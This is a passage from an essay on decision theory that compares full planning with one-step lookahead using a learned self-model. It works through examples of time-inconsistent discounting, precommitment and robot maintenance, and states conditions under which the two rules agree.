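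One-step lookahead also resembles sophisticated choice, since both plan around the agent's later behaviour. But a sophisticated agent derives that behaviour from the preferences it will have, while an agent with a learned self-model extrapolates it from its past actions, so each can make prediction errors that the other would avoid.

In the choice between 4 and 6, a sophisticated agent can predict the reversal on the first day from its discount weights alone. An agent with a learned self-model may start with too little evidence to predict it. If the model assigns probability p to taking the 4, the agent values leaving the choice open at 3 − p, so it gives up 0.4 to bind itself only if p is above 0.4. An agent that starts with p = 0.2 doesn't bind itself, and it takes the 4 the next day. It has to make this mistake at least once before its record contains evidence of the reversal.

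Suppose instead that the professor will still value the review at 10 when the time comes, but tends to get distracted. A calculation from his preferences predicts that he will write it. But he has written only three of the ten reviews he accepted, so a more accurate forecast is 0.3. A learned self-model can also account for faults and damage, which have nothing to do with preferences.

Securitism suggests that an agent could combine planning with a self-model by maximising over as many steps as its present decision can settle and leaving the remaining steps to the self-model. If a robot can start a two-step routine that always runs to the end, it can safely treat the routine as one action. The agent that halves future rewards can't treat "wait tomorrow" this way unless it binds itself to waiting.

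Similar questions arise whenever an agent stops planning early. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) studies decision trees that stop before the end, with the agent's own evaluation in place of the missing branches. That evaluation could represent either the best the agent can do from there or what it expects to do. For the professor, the first would be 10 and the second would be 3.

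 The designer of such a truncated tree has to decide which of the two it means.

### What each rule costs

An agent that uses full planning can choose plans it will never complete, as happens when an action locks its actuators. Full planning can also make self-improvement look pointless. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes Apathetic Andy, who can play video games tonight or read the philosopher Peter Singer. He will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads Singer tonight, although he could give it either way.

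Suppose the donation is worth 10 and the games are worth 1. Under full planning, Andy assumes he will donate in either case, so he values the games at 11 and reading at 10. He plays, doesn't donate, and ends up with 1. With an accurate self-model, he would value the games at 1 and reading at 10, so he would read and then donate.

One-step lookahead has the opposite weakness, because it treats the agent's own failings as facts to work around. A robot that correctly predicts it would do careless work declines the job. Like the murderer, an agent might do some harm now to prevent itself from doing greater harm later. McKinsey's ranking of duties suggests that designers would benefit from calculating both values. The professor's values are 10 and 3, so designers could gain 7 by improving his later choices instead of just predicting them.

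A forecast can also cause the failure it predicts. This happens to the investor that never invests, whose forecast is wrong, but even a correct forecast can have this effect if an agent's preferences reverse.

Suppose a robot counts everything after today at half its value. Each day it can do maintenance, which costs 1 that day and brings 1.5 the next. Maintenance today is worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, while maintenance on any later day is worth 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25. What the robot does depends on its forecast:

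- If it assumes that it will follow today's best plan, it skips maintenance today and plans to start tomorrow. It does the same every day, which Strotz called the "mañana effect".
- If it predicts that it will skip maintenance in future whatever it does today, it skips today as well, and the forecast comes true.
- If it predicts that maintenance today will lead to maintenance on the next ten days, and that skipping today will lead to ten days of skipping, maintenance is worth −0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.25. It does the maintenance, and if it makes the same prediction every day, this forecast comes true too.

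The second and third robots have the same preferences and accurate self-models, but only the third maintains itself. The second robot wouldn't learn from more data that it was missing anything. Its designers could start it with a record of regular maintenance, or use a constant discount rate. With γ = 0.9, maintenance today is worth −1 + 1.35 = 0.35 whatever the robot predicts about later days.

### When the rules agree

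Full planning and one-step lookahead make equally good choices under three conditions:

- The agent's preferences are stable, which includes discounting at a constant rate.
- It will be free to take its preferred action at every later step.
- Its environment model and self-model are correct, including for situations it never reaches.

The argument works backwards from the last step of a finite task. There the agent will take the action it then considers best, and because its preferences are stable, it already considers that action best today. A correct self-model predicts that action, so the value it forecasts equals the planner's maximum. The two rules therefore assign the same values one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each step back to the present. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents also make the same choices, because the best plan today is one the agent will want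 to follow tomorrow.

The rules can agree in particular cases even without stable preferences. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies people whose tastes change but who never revise their plans. The agent that halves future rewards also keeps to its plan if the later reward is 9 instead of 6. It compares 2 with 4.5 today and 4 with 4.5 tomorrow, so it prefers to wait on both days. Its preferences reverse only when the later reward is between 4 and 8.
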